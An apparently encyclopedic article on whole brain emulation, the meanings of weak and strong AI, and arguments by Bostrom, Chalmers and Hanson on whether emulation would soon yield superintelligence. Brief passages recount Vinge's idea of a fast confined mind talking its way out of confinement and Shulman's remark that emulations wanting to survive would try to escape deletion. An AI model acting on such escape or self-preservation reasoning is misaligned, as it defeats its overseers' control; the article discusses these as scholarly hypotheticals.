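# Weak and strong AI: would emulating a human brain quickly lead to superintelligence?

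## What "weak" and "strong" mean, and what a brain emulation is

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of making an artificial mind by copying a particular human brain into a computer, in enough detail that the computer model does what the brain would have done. Nobody has done this for a human brain, but forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have argued since the 1990s about what would happen if someone did. A working emulation would start with a human's abilities. Some forecasters expect minds far more capable than ours to follow soon afterwards. Others expect mainly a large number of fast human minds, and still others think the question will never arise because a different kind of AI will arrive first.

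The words "weak" and "strong" have three unrelated meanings in this argument. Many people use "weak AI" for a program that does one job, such as playing chess, and "strong AI" for a machine that can do any task a person can. (Narrow AI and general AI are clearer names.) The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, used the same words to distinguish a program that models a mind from one that has a mind. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, used them to distinguish a superhuman mind that is only faster than ours from one that is better. The question about emulation depends on Vinge's distinction. The other two matter mostly for describing what an emulation would be when first switched on.

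### A model of a mind, or a mind

Weak AI, in Searle's sense, is the view that the computer is a tool psychologists can use to state and test their theories more rigorously. Strong AI is the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things, and that the program also explains how people understand them. Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but the program could infer that he didn't, because Schank's team had given it information about restaurants. Someone who accepts only weak AI would call the program a model of how people fill such gaps, while a proponent of strong AI would say the machine understood the story.

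Searle did not object to the weak reading. To argue against the strong one, he imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which symbols to hand out in reply to the ones he receives, based only on their shapes. With good enough rules, his answers would look exactly like a native speaker's, but he still would not understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running Schank's program has nothing that he lacks in the room, so it does not understand the hamburger story either.

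Brain emulation is a difficult case for Searle's Chinese room argument, and critics raised it early. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the brain simulator reply, in which a program reproduces every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, so that the computer works the way the brain does. Searle responded by imagining the man in the room operating a huge set of pipes and valves arranged like the speaker's neurons. Surely, he argued, nothing there understands Chinese. Other philosophers distrust intuitions about systems of that size. Paul and Patricia Churchland pointed out that no single neuron understands English, although a whole brain does. In another reply, surgeons replace a patient's failing neurons one at a time with artificial ones that do the same job. The patient's behaviour never changes, and it is hard to say after which operation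 he stops meaning what he says.

Forecasting doesn't require settling this dispute. In Searle's example, the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he denied that good answers prove understanding. An emulation of an engineer that understood nothing, in his sense, would still produce the engineer's designs. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) defines superintelligence by what an intellect can do and leaves open whether it has experiences. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008), the standard technical roadmap, distinguishes three terms. A brain emulator is software that models a brain's states and dynamics in fairly fine detail. A mind emulation is a brain emulator good enough to also produce a mind's experiences, and a person emulation is a mind emulation of a particular person. The forecasts require only a brain emulator that behaves like the original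 brain.

### Narrow and general AI

Narrow AI performs one task or a limited family of tasks, while general AI (often called AGI, for artificial general intelligence) can learn and perform about the whole range of intellectual tasks that a human can. A chess program, for example, is narrow. It may beat every human alive, but it cannot draft a contract, and more practice at chess will not help it to. A person who has never played chess can learn the game, and can also learn law and cooking. The ability to learn is an important part of the definition, because a machine that had a thousand skills but could never add another would lack an ability that any child has.

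A yes-or-no distinction worked well enough while every system was plainly narrow, but it works badly for language models, which do many things and do some of them poorly. In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a graded scheme, the "Levels of AGI". As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise it in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the scheme rates a system's performance separately from its breadth. A "Competent" general system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is rated "Virtuoso Narrow AI". The language models of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI", the level below Competent. The scheme has several grades of performance but only two of breadth, narrow and general.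 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), and proposed five degrees of generality based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, went further and scored the parts. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make that measurable they borrowed the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists have drawn from about a century of test results and that underlies most modern intelligence tests. They took ten broad abilities from it, gave each one 10 points out of 100, and adapted the tests that psychologists give to people. Their scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, were these:

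| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed on simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
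| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero on storing memories, which involves simple tasks such as recalling an address that came up earlier in the day or summarising the end of a novel draft that the user shared yesterday. Engineers work around this gap by feeding a model very long stretches of text at once, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the workaround is expensive and fails on jobs that need weeks of accumulated experience. They also warn against relying on the total score, because equal weights are one choice among many and a system with 90 points and a zero for storing memories would still have a kind of amnesia. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes, more strictly, that a system with such uneven scores fails the well-educated-adult test outright, since the test requires matching such an adult in every area.

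These scores are out of date, and GPT-5's 57% is best taken as a reading from 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues' web page still gave it as the newest figure in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), from November, still relied on their table. Newer models are more capable. On the research group Epoch AI's capability index, GPT-4 scores 126, Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 scores 153 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 of June 2026 scores 162. But a single index gives little information about how even a model's abilities are, so it can't be used to update the profile. Google DeepMind's follow-up to the 2023 levels, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), argues that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people.

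Some newer tests try to measure learning itself, which makes them closer than a quiz to the beginner at the chessboard. The nonprofit ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, without the cultural knowledge a model would usually rely on. A player has to apply what it learned on one level to the next, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

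An emulation would not acquire general intelligence in stages. If the copy is faithful, it would have the same profile as the person it is based on, with all ten abilities present from the start in ordinary human proportions. An emulation of a lawyer who cannot cook would know law and be able to learn to cook. Machine learning has moved toward generality by adding abilities over time. Developers first built systems for single games and single kinds of text, then language models that were strong on whatever the written record covers but, in GPT-4's case, had no score at all for sight or sound. They have been adding the missing abilities since.

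"From the first day" holds only if the emulation reproduces how the brain's connections change, as well as how they stood at the moment of scanning, because storing new memories depends on those changes. Bostrom mentions patients who lose the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and with it the ability to learn new facts. An emulation with frozen connections would presumably be similar. It could talk about its childhood but would not remember the conversation an hour later, which is roughly the complaint about GPT-5.

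### How to make an emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap for brain emulation after a 2007 workshop in Oxford with neuroscientists and specialists in scanning and computing. The plan is to scan a particular brain in detail and build a software model that, on suitable hardware, behaves in essentially the same way as the original.

They take the word "emulation" from computing, where it means something stricter than simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results. An emulation also reproduces the internal cause and effect that leads to them, at some chosen level of description. In symbols, let a system have a state $x(t)$ at each moment, with a rule that takes it to the next state given the input $I$, and another rule that turns the state into output:

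$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A second system, with state $X$ and update rule $F$, simulates the first if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if $F$ is also the same rule as $f$, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A familiar example is software that runs old programs on a new computer. It reproduces the old machine's processor and memory but not the voltages in the chips, because they don't affect what the programs do.

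Brains do not quite fit the strict version. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, which means that a tiny difference at the start grows until two nearly identical systems behave differently. No copy of a brain will therefore match its original for long. Sandberg and Bostrom loosen the requirement so that the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own random noise. Such a copy does something the original might well have done, but it can't be used to predict what the original will do days later.

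Technicians first preserve the brain chemically, embed it in a solid material and stain it to make the cells visible. They then image it in enough detail to show individual connections. This kind of scanning destroys the brain. The roadmap discusses non-destructive scanning and the gradual replacement of living tissue only in an appendix.

The scanner produces an enormous number of images, which software has to turn into a wiring diagram. The software corrects distortions, removes noise and fills in missing data. Then it traces each neuron's branches through the stack of images, finds the synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another), sorts the cells into types, and works out which cell connects to which. By Bostrom's 1998 figures, a human brain has about a hundred billion neurons with some five thousand synapses each, so even a tiny error rate leaves a great many wrong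 connections.

Besides a wiring diagram, the emulation needs a functional model, meaning the rules by which neurons respond to input and change over time. It also needs values such as the strength of each synapse, which software has to estimate from the scan. How much detail the rules need is the largest open question in the scheme. Sandberg and Bostrom define an emulation as a model that keeps all of a system's "relevant properties", and they say the crucial issue is which properties those are. In 1998 Bostrom expected that simple standardised units could replace neurons in the model. If he is wrong, and the chemistry inside each cell matters to thought, the scan must capture far more detail and the computer must do far more processing.

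The final step is to run the model. An emulated brain needs senses and muscles to show what it can do, so the roadmap includes a simulated body, which receives the brain's outgoing signals and sends back sensations of posture and movement, and a simulated environment with things to see, hear, smell, taste and touch. A robot body with cameras and microphones might work instead.

All of this assumes that a computer can reproduce what a brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom base this assumption on the physical Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute anything that a physical process computes. They add that the thesis, even if true, does not show that the computation is practical. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff reject this assumption and suggest that the brain relies on coherent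 quantum states inside its cells. Bostrom finds this implausible and assumes that such effects play no functional role in high-level thought. If Penrose were right, an ordinary emulation might not even behave like a person, which would be a more basic problem than the one Searle raises.

To emulate a brain, the builders need a database of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but they do not need to know why a given patch of cortex is organised as it is, or how the whole produces intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom think it "entirely possible" to have complete knowledge of the parts without that insight. So the first people to own a working emulation could have a mind on a computer and no clear idea which part to change to make it cleverer.

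### Copying the brain's rules instead of one person's brain

Bostrom's 1998 paper was mainly about what he called the bottom-up approach, in which a machine learns as a child does. The machine would run on powerful enough hardware and have what a child's brain has: suitable learning rules, a suitable initial structure and a rich stream of sensory input. Bostrom contrasted this with CYC, a huge encyclopedia-like database that a team had been filling by hand with facts and rules of thumb for over a decade. He doubted that such a project would ever convince a sceptic that superintelligence was on the way.

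Bostrom thought sensory input would be easy to provide, since cameras, microphones and robot limbs already existed. He guessed that the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, and expected one to be Hebbian learning, in which the connection between two neurons grows stronger when they are active together. The starting structure worried him more, because if each human faculty depended on its own intricate inborn circuit, engineers would have to reproduce every one. But he argued that the cortex is more flexible than that. When researchers rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features, and people who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. He concluded that the neuroscience needed might be quite limited, and offered what he called a wild guess of fifteen years.

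The fifteen years ended in about 2012 without a brain-derived general AI. Learning succeeded in place of hand-fed knowledge, but the other half of the idea, taking the rules from the brain, has mattered much less. Engineers train today's large language models with backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's errors to adjust its connections. Bostrom called backpropagation biologically unrealistic and expected it to scale badly beyond a few thousand neurons.

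In a 2005 postscript he described emulation, or "uploading", as an extreme version of the bottom-up method. The description fits in one respect, since an emulation's makers don't program in any knowledge. But the 1998 approach would produce something like a newborn, with the general human design and no memories, which somebody would have to bring up, while emulation produces an adult with memories. The 1998 approach also requires its builders to work out the brain's basic principles, which they could then presumably vary on purpose, whereas emulation lets them copy the brain's details without knowing those principles. It is therefore easier to argue that rapid improvement would follow the first human-level machine if that machine came from the 1998 approach than if it were an emulation.

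### From a human-level mind to a faster one and a better one

Vinge distinguished weak from strong superhumanity while discussing confinement. A weakly superhuman mind is like a human mind but much faster. He imagined a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly, and argued that over years of their own time the prisoner would find a way to talk themselves out. Strong superhumanity, he wrote, "would be more than cranking up the clock speed on a human-equivalent mind". He admitted that it is hard to say precisely what more, but he thought the difference was profound. He suggested that a dog's mind would never arrive at a human insight, however fast it ran.

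Bostrom adopted the idea under the name that is now standard. Weak superintelligence is a mind with about human abilities that runs much faster than a human, while strong superintelligence is a mind that is better in kind. The usual measure of an emulation's speed is the real-time factor, which is simulated time divided by clock time. At a factor of 1,000, an emulation would live through a year in a little under nine hours, and at Vinge's factor of a million, in about half a minute.

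Weak superintelligence may not meet Bostrom's own definition of superintelligence, which requires an intellect that far surpasses the most capable people in nearly everything, from creative scientific work to dealing with others and judging wisely. An emulation of an average clerk running at a thousand times normal speed would do far more work than the clerk but would not obviously be wiser. Bostrom also excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects (nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community"). By that reasoning, a million emulations working together would not qualify either, however much they got done.

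Bostrom's 2005 postscript links the terms in the order that the debate has followed since. First, somebody emulates a brain and has a human-level mind. On a fast enough computer, that emulation is weakly superintelligent without any change to its design. Then somebody alters its architecture, perhaps by adding neurons, rearranging connections or adjusting the learning rules, and produces a mind that is better as well as faster. Bostrom is more cautious about this last step. He writes that the emulation on a fast computer "would be" weakly superintelligent, but that improving its architecture "might be possible". The caution is justified, because speeding up the emulation takes only more computing power than running it in real time, while improving it requires somebody, possibly the emulation itself, to discover which changes help in a brain that its makers may have copied without understanding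 it.

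## The case that superintelligence would soon follow

The best-known argument that superintelligence would arrive soon after human-level AI comes from a short passage in Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). After arguing that engineers could reach human-level AI by the bottom-up approach, Bostrom gave four reasons why AI would not stay at that level for long. He did not apply the idea to brain emulation until 2005. The version for emulations also needs an argument about experiments, which Bostrom and others supplied later.

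### Bostrom's four reasons

Human-level AIs could work on AI. They would help to build better AIs, which would help to build still better ones, in what Bostrom called a positive feedback loop. But his paper also mentions that a new chip took about 400 engineers to produce, so a machine with the abilities of one engineer would add little to such a team. The loop would be powerful only if the machines were numerous, fast, cheap, or better than the people they worked with.

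Forecasters still disagree about this loop, although they are now thinking of AIs that are not copies of brains. In a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave a chance of around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an "intelligence explosion", a runaway version of the loop, will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029.

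Faster processors would bring superintelligence closer even if the machines contributed nothing to research. Bostrom argued that, with no software improvements or new skills, a human-level program moved to hardware twice as fast after 18 months would think twice as fast, and "after a few more doublings" it would be a weak superintelligence. If its speed kept doubling every 18 months, the program would run at 8 times human speed after four and a half years and about 1,000 times after fifteen, so this route to superintelligence would take years.

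This argument also depends on Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles at regular intervals, and Bostrom doubted that the law would predict much beyond about 2012. Anyone who expects the first emulation decades after that needs another reason to expect fast hardware. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) describes one, called a hardware overhang. If computers improve faster than the software for digital minds, whoever first gets such a mind working may already have far more computing power than it needs. For an emulation, the slow part could well be the scanning or the functional model, in which case the first emulation might run fast from the start. But if computing power is the last piece to arrive, the first emulation will run at human speed or slower until better machines are available.

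The 1998 paper contains another possible source of speed, although Bostrom brought it in only to estimate how much hardware a brain needs. He calculated that simulating every neuron individually would take about $10^{17}$ operations per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had worked from the retina, part of whose job computers could already do, and arrived at about $10^{14}$ for the whole brain. Bostrom thought engineers might close this gap by replacing each group of about a thousand neurons with a simpler unit that does the same work. He added that they might manage this only after they had a complete simulated brain to study. If so, the owner of a neuron-by-neuron emulation could later speed it up on the same machine by a factor of

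$$\frac{10^{17}}{10^{14}} = 1{,}000.$$

This is a bet about brains, since it requires that groups of neurons do something simple enough to summarise.

Bostrom's third reason was that AIs could copy each other's skills. Every human expert has to learn a field from the beginning. If one AI became outstanding in some field, later AIs could load its program or its table of connection strengths and immediately perform equally well. Bostrom concluded that the achievements of AIs are "additive" in a way that human achievements mostly are not. He left open whether engineers could also combine the best parts of several AIs, because that would depend on how standardised the parts were.

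Bostrom later wrote that this works less well for emulations. In a passage of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which the forecasting group AI Impacts reprinted as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, he explains that minds can swap skills as data files only if they store them in a common format, and first-generation emulations would not. Two people who speak French have presumably learned it with different sets of connections, so there is no French file to move from one to the other. The owner of an emulated surgeon could still make as many copies as the hardware allowed, and each would start work fully trained. Sotala compares this with raising a child, who needs two or three decades before doing productive work and whose first 18 years cost an American family over $200,000. Copying would therefore produce a skilled workforce quickly, but not a single mind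 with the skills of both a surgeon and an engineer.

Finally, Bostrom expected the value of further improvements to "skyrocket" once AI reached the human level, and funding to rise with it. Companies would want the profits and armed forces would want the military advantage. He saw no natural point along the way at which opponents could stop development, though he allowed that strong political opposition might form at about the human level. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) called superintelligence the most important invention anyone would ever make. The funding argument applies almost unchanged to an emulation, because a working emulation could do paid work and its owners' competitors would want a better one.

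Bostrom predicted for these reasons that superintelligence would become "technologically feasible" not long after human-level AI. The reasons support weak superintelligence better than strong. Faster chips make the same kind of mind run faster, copying produces more of these minds, and funding pays for more research. Only the feedback loop could produce a qualitatively better mind, and only if the researchers in it, human or emulated, can find changes that improve a brain.

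### Finding a better brain by trial and error

In his 2005 postscript Bostrom did not say how anyone would improve an emulation's architecture. The 2014 book suggests a method. With an emulation, he writes, "one could easily trial what happens" after adding neurons to one area of the cortex, or after making the neurons there more or less excitable. Carl Shulman and Kaj Sotala had described such experiments before the book came out. Together, their arguments come to this:

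1. The makers of an emulation can pause it, save it, copy it, change one part of a copy, test that copy, and return to the saved version if the change does harm. This is an engineering fact about software.
2. Nobody can do this with a living brain. Drugs and surgery change living brains, but doctors have no saved version to go back to and no identical brain for comparison. This is a fact about biology and medicine.
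3. The makers can add processors and memory, and so simulate more neurons, without fitting them into a skull. This is an engineering fact, but whether the extra neurons would be of any use is a bet about brains.
4. The makers would therefore test a great many designs close to the human one. This is a forecast about what people would choose to do and could afford.
5. Some of those designs would be better than the human one, and the tests would find them reasonably soon. This is a bet about brains.

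If all five are true, strong superintelligence follows emulation after however long the search takes.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described how experimenters might search for ways to improve an emulation. They would first teach thousands or millions of copies of it by different methods, test them all, use the best performers as the template for the next "generation", and delete the rest. They could then do the same with software changes that mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic differences. Some improvements would work only on that emulation, while others would carry over to unrelated ones.

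Better teaching doesn't assume that altering a brain can improve it, but it would presumably produce only a very well-taught human mind. Changes to the emulation's software could in principle take it beyond the human range. Shulman expected most of these changes to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive. His scheme depends on deleting the failures to free computing power for the next trial. An emulation with an ordinary person's wish to survive would prefer to escape, and Shulman's paper is largely about groups of copies who would accept deletion for a shared aim. Without such volunteers, or experimenters willing to override their subjects, far fewer changes could be tried than the hardware allows.

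A simple calculation shows why the number of copies matters so much. If a fraction $p$ of possible changes would help, then testing $n$ of them, chosen independently, finds at least one that helps with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If only one change in 10,000 is helpful, testing 10,000 changes gives a 63% chance of finding at least one that helps, and testing 50,000 gives a 99% chance. The owner of a cheap emulation could run the equivalent of 50,000 experimental operations on the same patient, which no hospital could do. If no change helps, $p$ is zero and no number of trials will be enough.

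Each trial also needs enough computing power to run a whole mind for as long as the test lasts. Sotala points out that some changes may cause harm only in the long run, so experimenters would have to test the copies intensively for a long time. If each test takes one simulated month, 50,000 tests add up to more than 4,000 simulated years. A single machine running one emulation at 1,000 times human speed would need about four years for that, and a thousand such machines would need about a day and a half. If the first emulation fills the world's largest computer and runs at human speed, the same search would take more than 4,000 years. A hardware overhang therefore matters even more for the search than for speed.

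The strength of the experiment argument is that the makers would not need to understand the brain they had copied. Sotala discusses AI researcher Richard Loosemore's view that there may be no clear way to derive the behaviour of a whole mind from the rules its parts follow. If Loosemore is right, nobody could work out by theory alone which change to make. Sotala accepts that this would slow improvement, but notes that the makers could still explore related designs systematically.

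### Why better designs might be close to ours

The assumption that some brain designs close to ours are better rests largely on a comparison with other apes. Human brains are about three and a half times the size of chimpanzee brains, and in the passage reprinted by AI Impacts, Bostrom infers from the difference in achievements that small changes in volume and wiring can have large effects. In his 1998 paper, he argued that the human line outstripped the other apes too quickly for evolution to have built much detailed new content into the brain, so the difference might come from "relatively simple changes in just a few basic parameters". An experimenter who found those parameters in an emulation could try changing them further.

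A sperm whale's brain is about five times as large as a human's, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that size explains the difference in intelligence. Bostrom agreed in 1998 that a large cortex is evidently not enough, and suggested that whales and dolphins might lack something quite small, such as an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships. If he is right, one small change can matter enormously, but adding neurons alone might not help at all.

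A more serious limitation of the comparison with apes is that it shows an ape's brain could be improved, but not whether a human brain could still be improved in similar ways. Many small changes to the human brain have presumably already arisen, and natural selection preserved the useful ones. The best candidates for an experimenter are therefore changes that would have helped our ancestors think but harmed them too much in other ways. Bostrom's book lists several such drawbacks of a larger brain: it has to fit inside a skull, it needs energy and cooling, and it takes longer to develop. Adding neurons to an emulation requires only more computing power.

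He also lists the slowness of nerve signals, but that limit is much looser. He calculates that a brain must be smaller than about 0.11 cubic metres for any two of its parts to exchange a signal and a reply within ten milliseconds. That is roughly eighty times the volume of a human brain, so something else must have kept ours small. An electronic system could be about the size of a dwarf planet and still meet the same time limit.

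A larger brain might be able to consider more things at the same time. People can hold only four or five items in working memory, and Bostrom suggests that a mind with more room might grasp at once complex relationships that we have to work through step by step. Sotala suggests that extra parallel computing power could let a mind follow more trains of thought and weigh more considerations together, even if it didn't make the mind any faster.

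It is less clear whether an emulated adult could use added cortex. Some of the evidence Bostrom cited in 1998 suggests that it could. The cortex is similar in structure across its regions and even across species, which suggests that it is general-purpose and that more of it could learn more. But the experiments he relied on, such as the rerouting of vision in newborn ferrets, mostly concern changes early in life, and an adult might not be able to learn to use the extra cortex. Experimenters might have to emulate a young brain and raise it. If the emulation ran 1,000 times as fast as a biological brain, a twenty-year upbringing would take about a week, provided that its teachers and surroundings ran equally fast.

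Some proposals would add new mental machinery rather than just adjust what is already there. Bostrom notes that seeing feels easy to us and solving geometry problems feels hard because we have dedicated neural machinery only for seeing. A mind with similar machinery for engineering or programming would have a great advantage. Sotala describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", which would recognise programs as the visual cortex recognises objects. Just as we see a blue cup as blue in both yellow and red light, a mind with a codic cortex would simply see that two programs that compute the same numbers by different methods were the same program.

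That would be strong superintelligence by any reasonable standard, but there is little reason to expect trial and error to produce it. A designer would have to know which features of a program the new region should pick out and how to connect it to the rest of the brain. Adding neurons or changing their excitability requires far less knowledge, so it would be easier to do first, but it is much less certain to produce a qualitatively better mind.

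### What Bostrom has said since

Bostrom was never as certain about dates as his 1998 abstract suggests. In it, he promised to outline "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, since someone could also make a case against, and he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. That estimate is consistent with his view that superintelligence would follow soon after human-level AI, because that view is about the time between the two rather than when either will arrive.

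In 2014 he still expected the gap to be short. Human-level machine intelligence was very likely if progress continued, he wrote in an article for The Conversation, "and shortly thereafter, superintelligence". He said he had no strong opinion about when. In *Superintelligence* he took a fast or moderately fast transition seriously but did not exclude a slow one. The book expresses the pace as a ratio,

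$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R},$$

where $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ is "optimisation power", the effort that goes into improving it, and $R$ is "recalcitrance", its resistance to being improved. Bostrom offers no unit of intelligence, so the equation can't yield a date, but it is useful for sorting the arguments. Copies, speed and funding all increase $O$ for an emulation. If hardly any change to a human brain improves it, $R$ is high, and the additional effort may achieve little.

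Emulation has become less important in Bostrom's forecasts. In the 2014 article he thought that work on it would probably lead first to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's principles without copying a particular brain. By 2025 he was talking about existing AI. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) reports an interview in which he said "It's all happening now" and added that the world seemed to be on track towards AGI. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) discusses when to launch a superintelligent AI and mentions mind uploading only as one of the more radical benefits that might come afterwards, which reverses the order of his 2005 postscript. He also allows that there may be a gradual series of advances and deployments instead of a single launch.

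## The case that emulation gives many fast human minds, not better ones

Bostrom's route to strong superintelligence requires somebody to find changes that improve a copied brain. The philosopher David Chalmers and the economist Robin Hanson both doubt that emulation would provide them. Chalmers argues that better copying does not make better minds, though he expects emulations to help people find some other method that does. Hanson instead describes emulations that transform the world within a year or two while their minds stay close to the human range.

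### Why a better copy is not a cleverer one

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out the argument for superintelligence as a chain of premises. He defines "AI" as an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He also assumes that speed and intelligence are independent, so making a system faster does not by itself make it more intelligent. By these definitions, an emulation of an average accountant is still only AI at a million times human speed, and weak superintelligence in Vinge's sense does not count as AI+.

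The argument then runs:

1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon.

Chalmers assumes in each premise that nothing, such as a war or a ban, stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades, although he thinks years would not be unreasonable for the later steps.

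Emulation supports the first premise much better than the second. Chalmers's first reason for expecting AI is that the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it, and the result would be AI. The second premise, which he calls the extension premise, depends on how people make the first AI. If they use an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems, they will soon improve it and get AI+. Most of this follows from the definition, so the claim that needs defending is that the method will be extendible.

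Some methods of creating intelligence cannot be improved to produce greater intelligence. The usual way to create a human-level intelligence is to have a baby, and Chalmers remarks that better sex does not lead to more brilliant babies. Emulation has a similar limit. Improvements matter a great deal early on, because a crude copy of a brain may not think at all. But once the copy behaves as the original would, a sharper scan or a more accurate model of each neuron only brings it closer to the same person, so even a perfect emulation of a mediocre chess player would play mediocre chess.

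Machine learning has no such built-in limit. A developer can change the learning algorithm or train for longer and reasonably hope for a more capable system, which is roughly what happened between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Chalmers expects similar improvement from artificial evolution, in which a programmer breeds AIs through variation and selection, and from programs written by hand.

He concludes that emulation "will not on its own suffice for AI+", but he describes ways it could lead there. Emulated researchers, working on fast hardware or in large groups, might create AI+ much sooner than biological researchers could. People might also modify emulations to make them more intelligent, or study them to learn how thinking works and use that knowledge to design something better. His argument only requires that a method that is not extendible soon lead to one that is, which he finds plausible.

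Only modification would make the emulation itself a better mind. On the other two routes, emulated people no cleverer than their originals could build a superintelligence that is not an emulation. So strong superintelligence could soon follow emulation even if nobody ever improves a copied brain.

Chalmers also considers whether humans are at a local maximum of intelligence, meaning that no easy path leads from minds like ours to better ones. He sees little reason to believe this, but does not rule it out. A local maximum would be a bigger problem for emulation than for machine learning, because anyone who modifies an emulation has to start from the human design. Separately, his third premise is weak where it relies on the "proportionality thesis", which holds that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems.

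### Two replies from the 2009 Singularity Summit

Chalmers had presented the argument at the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009. A blogger for The New Atlantis (2009) who attended summarised him as saying that neither reproduction nor brain emulation is an extendible method, and that simulated evolution is the most plausible way to get beyond human intelligence.

Later that day, the inventor Ray Kurzweil replied from the stage that nobody was proposing to emulate a brain and stop there, because the engineering work would allow us to understand intelligence. The New Atlantis' blogger complained that Kurzweil and his followers had never explained how this would happen, and asked whether copying something at a very low level must reveal its higher-level structure. Copying need not reveal that structure, as Sandberg and Bostrom had already accepted in their roadmap. Kurzweil's reply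 is more convincing as a claim about what researchers could do with an emulation once they had one, which is close to what Chalmers thought.

Three days after the talk, another reply, *More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, appeared on the blog of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes future technologies. The post is unsigned, but J. Storrs Hall very probably wrote it, since he answered a reader's question underneath it and his *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as the institute's president in 2009 and 2010. Hall argued that human societies are already superintelligences. He suggested putting a thousand emulated brains in a box, running them as fast as the hardware allows, giving them whatever they need to communicate, and trying different ways of organising them to see which works best. He saw no reason why such a box would not be a superintelligence, given that the scientific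 community has increased its knowledge exponentially for 500 years.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers only single intellects, so it excludes a group of emulated brains. Hall anticipated something like this objection, noting that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and others think an individual mind already works as a society of simpler parts. His more useful point is that a laboratory that cannot improve a brain can still improve how a group of brains is organised, by experiment and without knowing anything about neurons. Emulation may therefore be extendible in the sense that matters to an employer or a government, even if every member of the group stays the same.

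It is unclear how much adding more minds would help. When a reader asked Hall how many minds a superintelligence would take, and whether doubling the number would double the result, he gave no number. He guessed that a range of temperaments and talents would matter more than IQ, with members who differ in how easily they get bored and in whether they prefer detail or the big picture.

### Hanson's first emulation and its running costs

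Hanson assumes that emulation works and uses ordinary theories of supply and demand to ask what people would do with it. He made an early version of this argument in *Emulations Go Foom* (Hanson 2008), part of a debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether AI might suddenly and drastically improve itself ("foom").

His story begins with investors. An emulation that costs more to run than any human worker earns, after allowing for its speed, is of little direct use. Exclusive rights to make one that costs less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. Hanson reckoned that dozens of groups would try once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would run out of money within a decade, and eventually one would produce an emulation that was "clearly sane and cooperative". He could not imagine many different ways of doing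 it, so he expected the nearest competitors to be about a year behind at most. (Shulman disagreed, and thought that a leader with millions of loyal copies could pull much further ahead.)

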